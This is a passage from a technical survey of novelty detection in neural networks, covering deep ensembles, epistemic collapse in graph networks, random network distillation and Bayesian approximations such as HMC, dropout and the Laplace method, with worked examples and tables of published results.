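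The pattern was less regular for text. Barkley and colleagues averaged the internal vectors that Qwen3, a family of language models, computes for the words of a sentence. One task was to detect unsupported requests in CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose from 0.856 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 with 4 billion. When the ID data were film reviews and the OOD data came from other text collections, the AUROC rose only from 0.939 to 0.951, while BERT, a much older and smaller language model, reached 0.965.

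These tests cover new object classes, images from a different dataset, unsupported requests and text from a different source. None isolates covariate shift, such as blur, bad weather or a change of medical scanner. Barkley and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not cover every type of data or deployment, and that harder shifts still need testing.

Pretraining also complicates what counts as novel. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection used to pretrain some networks. Li and colleagues found that detection with the softmax score improved sharply for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, though their ordinary accuracy hardly changed. DINOv3's pretraining set has about 1.7 billion images and probably includes many of the kinds of object in CIFAR-100 and NINCO. The 2026 results therefore show that a large network can distinguish one task's data from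 other things it has probably seen. They are weaker evidence about inputs that were also missing from its pretraining, such as scans from a new kind of instrument.

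## Disagreement within an ensemble

A feature distance depends on which features one network learned. A deep ensemble instead uses several networks, trained separately on the same task, and treats their disagreement as a sign of novelty. The networks should make similar predictions for familiar inputs because they all fit the same training data, but training constrains their predictions much less elsewhere. However, training doesn't force them to disagree about novel inputs, and studies from 2026 have found types of network that hardly disagree.

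### Training and combining the networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed the method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks. For a classifier, it works as follows:

1. Choose the number of networks, M. The recommended default is five.
2. Give each network different random starting weights.
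3. Train each network separately on the whole training set, presenting the examples in a different random order.
4. For a new input, run all M networks and average their probabilities.

The training loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is one. The novelty score can be the entropy of the networks' averaged probabilities, or only the part of that entropy that comes from disagreement between the networks.

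Lakshminarayanan and colleagues optionally add copies of the training inputs, altered slightly in the direction that increases the loss. This helped on some datasets. They also tried training each network on a random sample drawn with replacement, a common way to make ensembles of decision trees more varied. Such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and the results got worse. Random starting weights and a random order of training examples were enough to make the networks differ.

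For regression, where the answer is a number y, each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². The loss for one training example is

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²),

plus a constant. If the squared error on similar examples averages 4, the loss is lowest when σ² is also 4, so the network learns to predict the size of its own errors. The ensemble's prediction μ* is the average of the M means, and its variance is

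σ*² = (1/M) Σ σ_m² + (1/M) Σ (μ_m − μ*)².

The first, aleatoric part is the average noise the networks predict. The second, epistemic part is the variance of their means, which measures how much they disagree.

### Five predictions at two inputs

Suppose five networks learn to predict delivery times in minutes from trips of up to 5 km. The table shows what they might predict for a 3 km trip and a 12 km trip, if every network predicts a noise variance of 4 for both trips.

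| Trip | Five predicted means | Average | Noise | Disagreement | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 km | 11.8, 11.9, 12.0, 12.1, 12.2 | 12 | 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| 12 km | 33, 35, 38, 40, 44 | 38 | 4 | 14.8 | 18.8 |

A single network would give a standard deviation of 2 minutes for both trips. The ensemble gives 2.0 minutes for the short trip and 4.3 minutes for the long one. At 3 km, the training examples keep all five curves close to the same value. There are no examples at 12 km, so the direction of each curve there depends partly on its starting weights.

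Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw this in an experiment with 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³, where combining five networks helped most far from the data. When the only measure of uncertainty was disagreement, calculated as the variance of five networks' predicted means, the results were worse than with networks that also learned the noise.

A classification ensemble can give an uncertain prediction even when each member is overconfident, as ReLU classifiers tend to be on inputs far from the training data. If three networks return "cat" at 99% for such an input and two return "dog" at 99%, the average probability of "cat" is only about 60%.

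But the networks share an architecture, a training set and a training method, so they may make the same mistakes. For instance, feature collapse could lead all five to label a dog as a cat. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, the networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Calibration under shift

A large comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in 2019 did much to establish deep ensembles as the standard method. They tested ensembles of ten networks against temperature scaling and several Bayesian approximations, including dropout, which switches off random units to get varied predictions from one network. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, each at five strengths. The methods had similar calibration errors under mild distortion, but the ensembles were the most accurate and the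 best calibrated under stronger distortion.

Results on other kinds of data were more mixed. Ensembles clearly did best on text from internet newsgroups, including newsgroups missing from the training data. A variational Bayesian method did better on rotated and displaced MNIST digits. On advertising data, dropout overtook ensembles on one measure of prediction quality once random values replaced more than 60% of the categorical entries.

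In Ovadia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, ensembles kept improving as they grew to 50 networks, but five networks gave most of the gain. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had also found that the first few networks gave most of the benefit on ordinary ImageNet images. Lower values are better for both measures below.

| Networks | Classification error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 |
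| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 |

The negative log-likelihood is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. On both measures, five networks achieved about 88% of the improvement that ten did.

An ensemble also has many more weights than one network, which might explain its advantage. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters, the units of a convolutional layer, and found no improvement under medium to strong shift. But doubling the filters only about quadruples the number of weights, whereas an ensemble of ten has ten times as many. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a single larger network could do as well.

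For novelty detection, the comparison has to separate two possible benefits of an ensemble. Averaging several networks can make predictions more accurate, but a larger network might do the same. Disagreement between the networks can also help identify unfamiliar inputs, which is the main reason to use an ensemble as a detector.

### Members that learn the same function

In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) measured these two benefits separately and found little of the second. Graph neural networks process connected data, such as molecules and road networks, by repeatedly combining each node's information with that of its neighbours. Across eight datasets, ensemble members made nearly the same predictions, which the researchers call epistemic collapse because the epistemic part of the uncertainty shrinks to almost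 nothing.

One study compared the likelihood that a single network and an ensemble of five networks assigned to the correct answers. For classification, the ensemble's likelihood was less than 1% higher, whereas the gain in well-known image experiments was about 20%. For regression, the gain was typically about 5% and at most about 14%. Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results, and under covariate shift the gain was still below 3%.

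To find out where the regression gains came from, Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's average prediction with the variance from one randomly chosen member. On two of the three datasets, this combination scored almost as well as the full ensemble, so nearly all the improvement there came from more accurate predictions. On the third, a graph of Wikipedia pages called Chameleon, disagreement between members contributed somewhat more, but the ensemble's calibration error was 0.266, compared with 0.137 for a single network.

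The clearest failure was in estimating traffic speeds at unmeasured places on a road network. The trivial baseline in the table predicts the same mean and variance everywhere. Lower values are again better.

| Method | Prediction error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial baseline | 16.4 | 1.37 |
| One graph network | 13.5 | 2.51 |
| Ensemble of five | 13.6 | 2.39 |
| Bayesian graph network | 13.4 | 1.32 |
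| Gaussian process on the graph | 11.1 | 0.98 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the baseline but was so overconfident that its likelihood was much worse. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes rose where it had training measurements. The Gaussian process's uncertainty rose away from the measurements, as a useful detector's should.

The members' weights differed. Averaging the weights into a single network generally made predictions worse than those of one member, which suggests that different weights had produced nearly the same function.

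### Why neighbouring nodes limit disagreement

Vieira and colleagues trace the collapse to the way graph networks smooth their predictions. Every member of the ensemble fits the labels at the training nodes, so each member's predictions there deviate from the ensemble's average by close to zero. If predictions change little between neighbours, so do these deviations, and they can become large only at nodes that are poorly connected to the training nodes.

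To make this precise, define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum of the squared differences between connected nodes. When the members fit all the training labels exactly, the total variance between members, added up over the nodes, satisfies

V ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ.

Here ρ is an upper limit on the members' average energy, E_min is the lowest energy of any predictions that fit the labels, and λ is larger when the unlabelled nodes are better connected to the training nodes. Suppose a single unlabelled node lies between two training nodes. A deviation of d at that node adds 2d² to the average energy, so λ is 2. If ρ exceeds E_min by at most 0.02, the members' variance at that node cannot exceed 0.01.

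The bound guarantees collapse only if ρ is close to E_min, and ρ depends on training as well as architecture. Smoothing alone cannot explain the road-network result, because the Bayesian graph network smooths its predictions similarly and still beat the trivial baseline. The theory fits the result for Chameleon, where neighbouring nodes often have different values. A network must allow sharper changes between neighbours to fit such data, which leaves more room for the ensemble's members to disagree.

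### Detecting novelty from small differences

An ensemble can still be a good novelty detector despite epistemic collapse. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) trained 19 combinations of uncertainty methods on three medical datasets. Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel, for instance to outline a nodule in a lung scan. In every combination with a separate epistemic component, the average epistemic uncertainty was less than 0.2 times the aleatoric uncertainty. Yet ensembles using epistemic uncertainty as the score were the best at OOD detection.

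This is possible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every familiar image has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.01 and every novel image has 0.02, the AUROC is 1, even if the aleatoric uncertainty is around 0.3. A detector that used the total uncertainty would compare values near 0.31 and 0.32, and ordinary variation in the aleatoric part could easily hide the difference. Christensen and colleagues tried scaling up the epistemic part by a constant factor before adding the two, but this did not work in practice.

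They also ranked the 19 combinations by average performance on OOD detection, calibration and matching the disagreements between human annotators. An ensemble of five ordinary segmentation networks had average ranks of 4.8, 1.6 and 2.5 on the three datasets, compared with 10.5, 4.3 and 5.4 for dropout. A likely reason is that each ensemble member is trained separately, whereas dropout gets all its variation from a single training run.

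All the OOD images showed the same kinds of anatomy as the training images. Some had artificial blur, noise or contrast changes, and others came from different eye cameras. The study therefore supports using ensembles to detect covariate shift in medical images, but gives no evidence about new classes. It also did not test feature distances or scores such as energy. Ensembles may work less well with larger networks. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier findings that epistemic collapse worsens as networks grow.

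### Why cross-validation folds are different

Many medical researchers already have five trained networks that look like a deep ensemble. The popular segmentation system nnU-Net uses five-fold cross-validation by default. It divides the training data into five parts, or folds, and trains five networks, leaving out a different fold each time to test that network. Researchers often use the disagreement between the five networks as a measure of uncertainty.

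*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) examined 14 segmentation studies published from 2020 to 2025. Seven described networks from cross-validation as a deep ensemble. In a deep ensemble, every member trains on all the data, so disagreement comes from random differences in training. In cross-validation, each network trains without a different fifth of the data, so disagreement also comes from differences in the training data.

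Suppose the only example of a rare tumour is in the third of five folds. The network trained without this fold may disagree with the other four about similar tumours, even though networks trained on all the data would recognise them. The disagreement then comes partly from withholding an example that the developer has.

Kirscher and colleagues compared the two kinds of ensemble on three datasets, using the same architecture and settings. Segmentation accuracy was nearly the same, but the deep ensembles were better calibrated.

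| Dataset | Calibration error, cross-validation | Calibration error, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| GoldAtlas (pelvic MRI) | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| CURVAS (abdominal CT) | 19.6% | 18.3% |
| RIGA (retinal photographs) | 19.9% | 17.9% |

Some of this improvement may come from each member of the deep ensemble having 25% more training data. The deep ensembles were also slightly better at ranking cases by the risk of a poor segmentation, but those differences were not statistically significant. On CURVAS and RIGA, the uncertainty from cross-validation matched disagreements between human annotators slightly better. Neither kind of ensemble was consistently better under distribution shift, although one of the shifted test sets had only four patients.

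### Cost and shared weights

An ensemble's computation and memory requirements grow in proportion to its number of networks, as *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) points out. Training five networks in parallel on separate machines takes less time than training them one after another, but the same total computation. Each new input must also pass through all five networks instead of one.

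Some variants reduce computation by sharing some of the weights or the training among members. One network can have several output layers, called heads, on top of the same hidden layers. A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at different points in a single training run. But sharing makes the members less independent, so they are more likely to make the same mistakes. Distillation instead trains one network to imitate the ensemble. If that network learns only the average prediction, it loses the disagreement that a novelty detector needs.

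### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) gets a similar signal from only two networks and needs no labels. Burda and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, developed it to help learning agents explore, by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. The first network, called the target, has random weights that never change. The second, the predictor, starts from different random weights and trains to reproduce the target's outputs on familiar data. If the target g and the predictor u each have K outputs, the novelty score is

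s(x) = (1/K) Σ (u_i(x) − g_i(x))².

The error should be small on the training data, where the predictor has learned the correct outputs, and larger on inputs unlike them.

An autoencoder also uses a prediction error as its score, but it has to reproduce its own input. A simple copying rule, such as projecting each point onto a line, can work just as well far from the training data. An RND predictor has to reproduce an arbitrary function of the input, and usually no simple rule does that. It also doesn't need a bottleneck, because copying the input would not give the right answer.

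Burda and colleagues acknowledge that sufficiently powerful training could find a predictor that matches the target on every input. This would be easy with linear networks. If each input has two coordinates, two training points in different directions determine a linear target, so a linear predictor that fits both has zero error everywhere. RND therefore needs a predictor that learns the target on familiar data but not elsewhere. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that in practice the novelty signal fades as the predictor generalises, and that the method requires suitable starting weights for the target.

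### The equivalence with ensemble variance

*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that RND and deep ensembles measure the same thing under idealised conditions. The layers must be infinitely wide, and training with squared error must run until it converges. The target, the predictor and the ensemble members must have the same architecture and draw their starting weights from the same distribution. In this limit there is no feature learning, meaning that training changes a network's outputs but not the features it computes them from.

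The trained network then has a simple form. Let f₀ be its function before training, X the training inputs and Y their labels. After training,

f(x) = f₀(x) − A(x)[f₀(X) − Y],

where A(x) is a row of numbers that depends on the architecture and the inputs but not on the starting weights. Because A(x)Y is the same for every member, the ensemble's variance v(x) comes entirely from f₀(x) − A(x)f₀(X).

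For an RND predictor that starts as u₀, the labels are the target's outputs g(X). Subtracting g(x) from the trained predictor gives the error

u(x) − g(x) = [u₀(x) − g(x)] − A(x)[u₀(X) − g(X)].

This has the same form as the varying part of an ensemble member, with u₀ − g in place of f₀. The functions u₀ and g are independent and have the same variance, so their difference has twice that variance. The expected squared error is therefore 2v(x), twice the ensemble variance.

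Corollary 3.2 of the paper omits the factor of one half, although its proof sketch divides by 2. Theorem 3.4 includes the factor and proves the stronger result that, for a predictor with K outputs, half the mean squared error has the same distribution as the sample variance of K + 1 ensemble members. Only the distributions match, so the two scores may differ for any particular set of starting weights.

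The theorem also shows how imprecise a small ensemble's disagreement can be. Under its assumptions, the standard deviation of the sample variance at a given input is √(2/K) times its average. For five members (K = 4) this is 71%, so the measured disagreement depends heavily on the members' starting weights. With 512 RND outputs it would be about 6%, and adding outputs to one network takes much less compute than training more networks.

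The labels Y do not appear in v(x), so in this limit an ensemble's disagreement depends only on its inputs, which is why RND can match it without labels. Real networks change their features to suit the task, which the theorem does not cover, and Zanger and colleagues leave open how RND error and ensemble variance are related at finite width. In their numerical test, the gap between the two shrank as the layers became wider, but the test used only two-layer networks and ten training points. They also designed a target that makes the RND error match the uncertainty of exact Bayesian inference in the infinite-width limit.

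## Bayesian approximations

A deep ensemble uses a handful of trained networks, while a Bayesian neural network averages over every possible setting of the weights, giving more influence to settings that better explain the training data. Disagreement among the plausible settings suggests that an input is novel. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of practical size, so researchers have developed several approximations. A closer approximation doesn't always detect novelty better, because even exact Bayesian inference can leave a model certain about inputs unlike its training data.

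### Prior, posterior and prediction

Bayesian inference starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weights w that the designer chooses before seeing any data. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. Let p(D | w) be the probability that a network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

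p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w).

For a new input x, the posterior predictive distribution averages the answers of all the networks, weighted by the posterior:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

Suppose a network's weights have only three possible settings, all with the same prior probability. If the settings assign probabilities of 0.02, 0.06 and 0.12 to the training labels, their posterior probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. For a new photo, the three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The posterior predictive probability of "cat" is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.39. Ordinary training would keep only the third network, which gives 0.2.

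A real network has millions of weights, and the integral has no exact formula. Evaluating it on a grid is infeasible, since ten values for each of a million weights would give 10^1,000,000 points. The posterior also has many separate regions of good fit, called modes, so a method that explores one can miss others. Researchers usually draw a limited number of weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average their predictions. The novelty score can then be the entropy of the averaged prediction or the mutual information, as with an ensemble.

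### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference

The most accurate way to draw such samples is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push, and simulates its motion across the posterior in many small steps. It then accepts or rejects the particle's final position. After enough repetitions, the accepted positions are samples from the true posterior.

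Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) has to take small steps. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) found that making the steps fifty times larger cut the average chance of accepting a proposed sample from 72.2% to 12.5%. Each step also requires computing a gradient over the entire training set, so a single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the data. They ran HMC on 512 specialised processors, for networks as small as a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and they offer it only as a standard for judging methods that need less computation.

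Even HMC is an imperfect standard. Izmailov and colleagues compared the variation between separate HMC runs with the variation within each run. The runs agreed closely on 91% of the predicted probabilities for CIFAR-10, but some weights had clearly different distributions in different runs. This result is reasonable for novelty detection, where predictions matter more than weights, but it doesn't prove that HMC explored the whole posterior.

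Networks sampled this way outperformed both standard training and deep ensembles on familiar data. They were also good at OOD detection, but their predictions were surprisingly poor under covariate shift. A likely reason is that the training data doesn't constrain some of the weights. If a corner pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it don't affect the fit, so their posterior is the same as their prior. When noise brightens that pixel, each sampled network responds differently and at random. This disagreement helps with OOD detection, but it makes classification less accurate when the noise should be ignored.

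Izmailov and colleagues also found that the predictions of deep ensembles were closer to HMC's than those of standard variational inference, one of the main Bayesian approximations. Ensembles are therefore a serious option for approximating the posterior.

### Four cheaper approximations

The methods that take less compute differ in their source of variation between networks and in whether they can use an already trained network.

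| Method | Source of the variation | Extra work before use | Work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational inference | A learned mean and variance for each weight | Training with twice the parameters | One pass per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off at random | None, if the network trained with dropout | One pass per sample |
| SWAG | Movement of the weights late in training | Some further training | One pass per sample |
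| Laplace approximation | Curvature of the loss around the trained weights | One calculation after training | About one pass, if only the last layer varies |
| HMC | Samples from the posterior itself | Up to tens of thousands of passes through the data per sample | One pass per sample |

Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member q(w) closest to the posterior. It does this by minimising

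−E_q[ln p(D | w)] + KL(q ‖ p(w)).

The first term rewards weights that fit the data, and the second penalises q for moving away from the prior. Usually, q gives each weight an independent Gaussian. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, objected that this doubles the number of parameters and takes longer to converge.

Assuming that the weights are independent also distorts the uncertainty. Suppose two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The best independent approximation gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The sum of the weights has a standard deviation of 1.95, but the approximation gives 0.62. Any output that depends on this sum will look about three times more certain than it should.

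Gal and Ghahramani's alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, builds on dropout, which many networks already use to prevent overfitting by switching off random units during training. Dropout is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network T times, and measures how much the outputs vary. Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout is equivalent to a form of variational inference for a deep Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions. The passes can run in parallel, so they need not add delay.

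"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" describes a test in which networks trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide made predictions far beyond the last date. Standard dropout and Monte Carlo dropout both returned senseless values, but only Monte Carlo dropout gave high uncertainty. The choice of unit strongly affected that uncertainty. With tanh units instead of ReLU, the spread was so small that the paper plots eight standard deviations instead of two to make it visible.

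The spread also depends on the dropout rate. Suppose an output is one weight times one feature, their product is 2, and dropout keeps the feature 90% of the time. The variance across passes is then 0.9 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.36. If the weight and the rate stay the same, the variance is 0.36 whether the network trained on a hundred examples or a million, although epistemic uncertainty should fall with more data.

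SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), which Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, continues training after the network has reached a good solution and records the weights along the way. It then fits a Gaussian to the recorded weights and samples networks from it. This takes little compute, but the Gaussian's spread comes from the randomness of training, so it depends on settings such as the learning rate. A single run also usually stays around one mode.

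The Laplace approximation places a Gaussian at the trained weights and sets its width by the curvature of the loss there. If a small change in a weight makes the fit much worse, the data determine that weight precisely. For a single weight, a second derivative of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and one of 4 gives 0.5. For many weights, the covariance is

Σ = H⁻¹,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of −ln p(w | D). A million weights would give H a trillion entries, so practical versions simplify the matrix or restrict the calculation to the last layer.

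Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, timed these versions for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Fitting the last-layer version took 23 seconds. Predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network. Two versions that covered all the layers took 100 and 151 seconds to make the same predictions.

### A limit on far-away confidence

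Restricting the Laplace approximation to the last layer may seem too crude to be useful, but it is enough to stop a two-class ReLU classifier's confidence from approaching 100% far from the data. Let h be the features of an input, and let the logit be w · h. If the last-layer weights have mean μ and covariance Σ, the logit has mean m = μ · h and variance v = hᵀΣh. Averaging the class probability over this distribution has no exact formula, but the standard probit approximation gives

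p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8))).

Far from the data along a straight line, the features grow in proportion to distance, and so do the mean m and the standard deviation √v. The ratio inside the exponential therefore approaches a constant.

Suppose the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.1 times the distance. The table's second column gives the ordinary network's confidence, and the third gives the Laplace result. The last column adds a variance of 0.001 times the cube of the distance.

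| Distance | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | With cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.993 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.99995 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The Laplace confidence levels off near 0.83. Far from the training data, almost every sampled network assigns a probability near 1 to one class, but the predicted class varies between networks. When a Gaussian's mean equals its standard deviation, about 84% of its samples are positive, so about 84% of the networks predict one class and 16% the other. The approximation's 0.83 is close to this 84% share.

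Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit is below 1 in every direction if the weights have some variance in every direction. The limit can still be very close to 1, since confidence levels off above 99.999% when the standard deviation is a tenth of the mean. When the standard deviation is ten times the mean, the limit is 54%. Assuming a larger prior variance can lower the limit, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. In one two-class task from CIFAR-10, average confidence on familiar images fell from 96.3% to 76.4%. The predicted class does not change, because the approximation never alters the sign of m.

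The theorem covers two classes. For more classes, Kristiadi and colleagues tested the idea using noise images with pixel values multiplied by 2,000 as the far-away inputs. The table gives AUROCs, with one minus the highest class probability as the score. The all-layer version is the slower of the two they timed.

| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
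| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.919 | 0.927 | 0.922 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-away noise | 0.109 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| MNIST | Far-away noise | 0.001 | 0.096 | 0.973 |

The gain was usually large on noise far from the training data, but it was less than one percentage point on real photographs. On MNIST, the last-layer version remained 99.9% confident even on this noise. The researchers also chose the prior variance partly based on its effect on ordinary noise images, so the test inputs resembled the ones they had used for tuning.

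In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig explain why confidence far from the data still levels off above chance. With finitely many ReLU features, the variance grows with the square of distance, so the standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. They add the effect of infinitely many more features mathematically, without enlarging the network, which makes the variance grow with the cube of distance. Confidence then falls to chance, or 1/K for K classes, as the last column of the distance table shows. The extension needs no retraining and doesn't change the mean prediction, but its basic version changes little near the data, so a fox that looks much like a dog would still go undetected.

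### Certainty where there is no data

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue that even the true posterior may detect novel inputs poorly. Many researchers had assumed it would detect them well, and blamed poor results on the approximations. Detection works only if the plausible models agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, and Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee that disagreement. Suppose there are only two candidate functions, which differ everywhere. A little data reveals which one is right, and all epistemic uncertainty disappears, even for inputs far from any example.

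To study exact inference, they used the fact that an infinitely wide Bayesian network is equivalent to a Gaussian process. The architecture determines the process's kernel k(x, x′), which measures how strongly the function's values at two inputs vary together. With training inputs X and noise variance σ², the posterior variance at x is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X)[k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹k(X, x).

This is the uncertainty before seeing any data minus the part that the data remove. Away from the data, the uncertainty depends on the kernel, and therefore on the prior over functions.

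Two simple priors show how much this matters. The first is a straight line through the origin, y = wx, where w has a prior variance of 1. The second uses the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2), under which the values at two inputs become unrelated as the inputs get farther apart. Suppose both models have ten training examples at x = 1, with a noise variance of 1.

| Input x | Variance, straight line | Variance, RBF kernel |
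|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

Both models follow Bayes' rule exactly, but only the RBF kernel gives the uncertainty a detector needs, which is low at the training examples and rises on both sides. The straight-line model has zero uncertainty at 0, where it has no data, because every line in its prior has the same value there. Its uncertainty is also the same at −1 as at 1.

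D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network lacks the properties that make the RBF kernel suitable for novelty detection. Its prior variance changes from input to input, and it compares two inputs by their lengths and the angle between them, not by the distance between them. On data from two Gaussian clusters, the uncertainty of a two-layer ReLU network did not follow the clusters. Finite networks sampled with HMC showed much the same pattern even at moderate widths, so the problem is not limited to infinite width.

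Other architectures did better, such as networks with cosine units, which gave uncertainty similar to the RBF kernel's. The prior on the weights also mattered, since two priors for the same network both fitted the data well but gave very different uncertainty away from it. Existing methods can choose a weight prior that produces desirable functions, but only within a region specified in advance. Specifying that region for unknown novelties is close to already having OOD examples.

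D'Angelo and Henning trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of MNIST digits and found a familiar test digit with much higher uncertainty than a picture from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. They had picked the familiar image with the highest uncertainty and the novel one with the lowest, so the comparison shows that the scores overlap but not how often. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge in an earlier version of the work, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, that their experiments cover only low-dimensional problems. The good OOD detection that Izmailov and colleagues report with HMC is therefore compatible with the objection that Bayes' rule alone doesn't make a network a good detector.

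A model that predicts better can have less of the uncertainty that a novelty detector relies on. D'Angelo and Henning used an RBF kernel and a periodic kernel to fit data from a repeating curve. The periodic kernel, which assumes that the curve repeats, had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty stayed low far outside the data. Whether this is a failure depends on the purpose of the detector. If the curve does repeat, the predictions there are correct, and an alarm would help only someone who wants to know that the input itself is unusual.

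D'Angelo and Henning also suggest a way to check a trained model without choosing OOD test sets. A developer can generate inputs for which the model has low uncertainty and see whether they look like the training data. If many of them don't, the model's uncertainty is too low on unfamiliar inputs. Bouman and Heskes similarly search for images that an autoencoder reconstructs too well.

### More data and a narrower posterior

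Another objection, from Li and colleagues, is that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior would shrink to a single setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty would vanish. Novel inputs would still exist, so they conclude that epistemic uncertainty can't measure novelty.

They illustrated this with a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They trained a new last layer on its features to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and applied a last-layer Laplace approximation. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed noticeably and OOD detection got worse, until it approached that of an ordinary classifier with fixed weights.

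The experiment identifies a real weakness of last-layer methods, which the straight-line model shares. With ten examples at x = 1, the model's variance at x = 4 is 1.45, but with a thousand it is only 0.016. A linear model has so few parameters that enough examples in one place determine its predictions everywhere. Li and colleagues' last layer had only 512 weights for each of its three classes.

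More training data can also raise the limit on confidence far from that data. Suppose the standard deviation of a logit equals its mean far from the data, so confidence levels off at 83%. If four times as much data halves the standard deviation and leaves the mean unchanged, the limit rises to 96%. With a hundred times as much data, the limit is above 99.999%.

The argument doesn't extend to every Bayesian model, because a flexible one can become certain where it has data and stay uncertain elsewhere. Under the RBF kernel, the variance at x = 4 stays at 1.00 whether there are ten examples at x = 1 or a thousand, because examples there give almost no information about an input so far away. A deep network with uncertainty over the weights in every layer is somewhere between these cases. It has a fixed number of weights, but many different settings of them can give the same outputs on the training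 distribution and different outputs outside it, and no amount of data from the training distribution will distinguish them. Whether these settings disagree enough to reveal a particular novelty depends on the architecture and the prior.

### Small training sets

If a narrow posterior is a weakness, Bayesian methods should be most useful when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* by training a small Bayesian network and an ordinary one with the same design on 500, 1,000 and 5,000 MNIST digits. The Bayesian score was the entropy of the average prediction from 500 networks sampled from the approximate posterior, and the ordinary score was the entropy of the single network's prediction.

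| Training images | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Bayesian | AUROC on Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | AUROC on Fashion-MNIST, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 0.524 | 0.831 |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 0.680 | 0.846 |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 0.793 | 0.942 |

With 500 images, the Bayesian network was also a much better classifier, which may account for part of its advantage. With 5,000 images, the two networks were almost equally accurate, but the Bayesian score was still much better. The Bayesian score's AUROC also rose as the training set grew, the opposite of what Li and colleagues observed. But Raina and Schmah trained the whole network, so more data improved its features, whereas Li and colleagues kept the features fixed. An experiment with 5,000 images also can't establish what would happen with millions.

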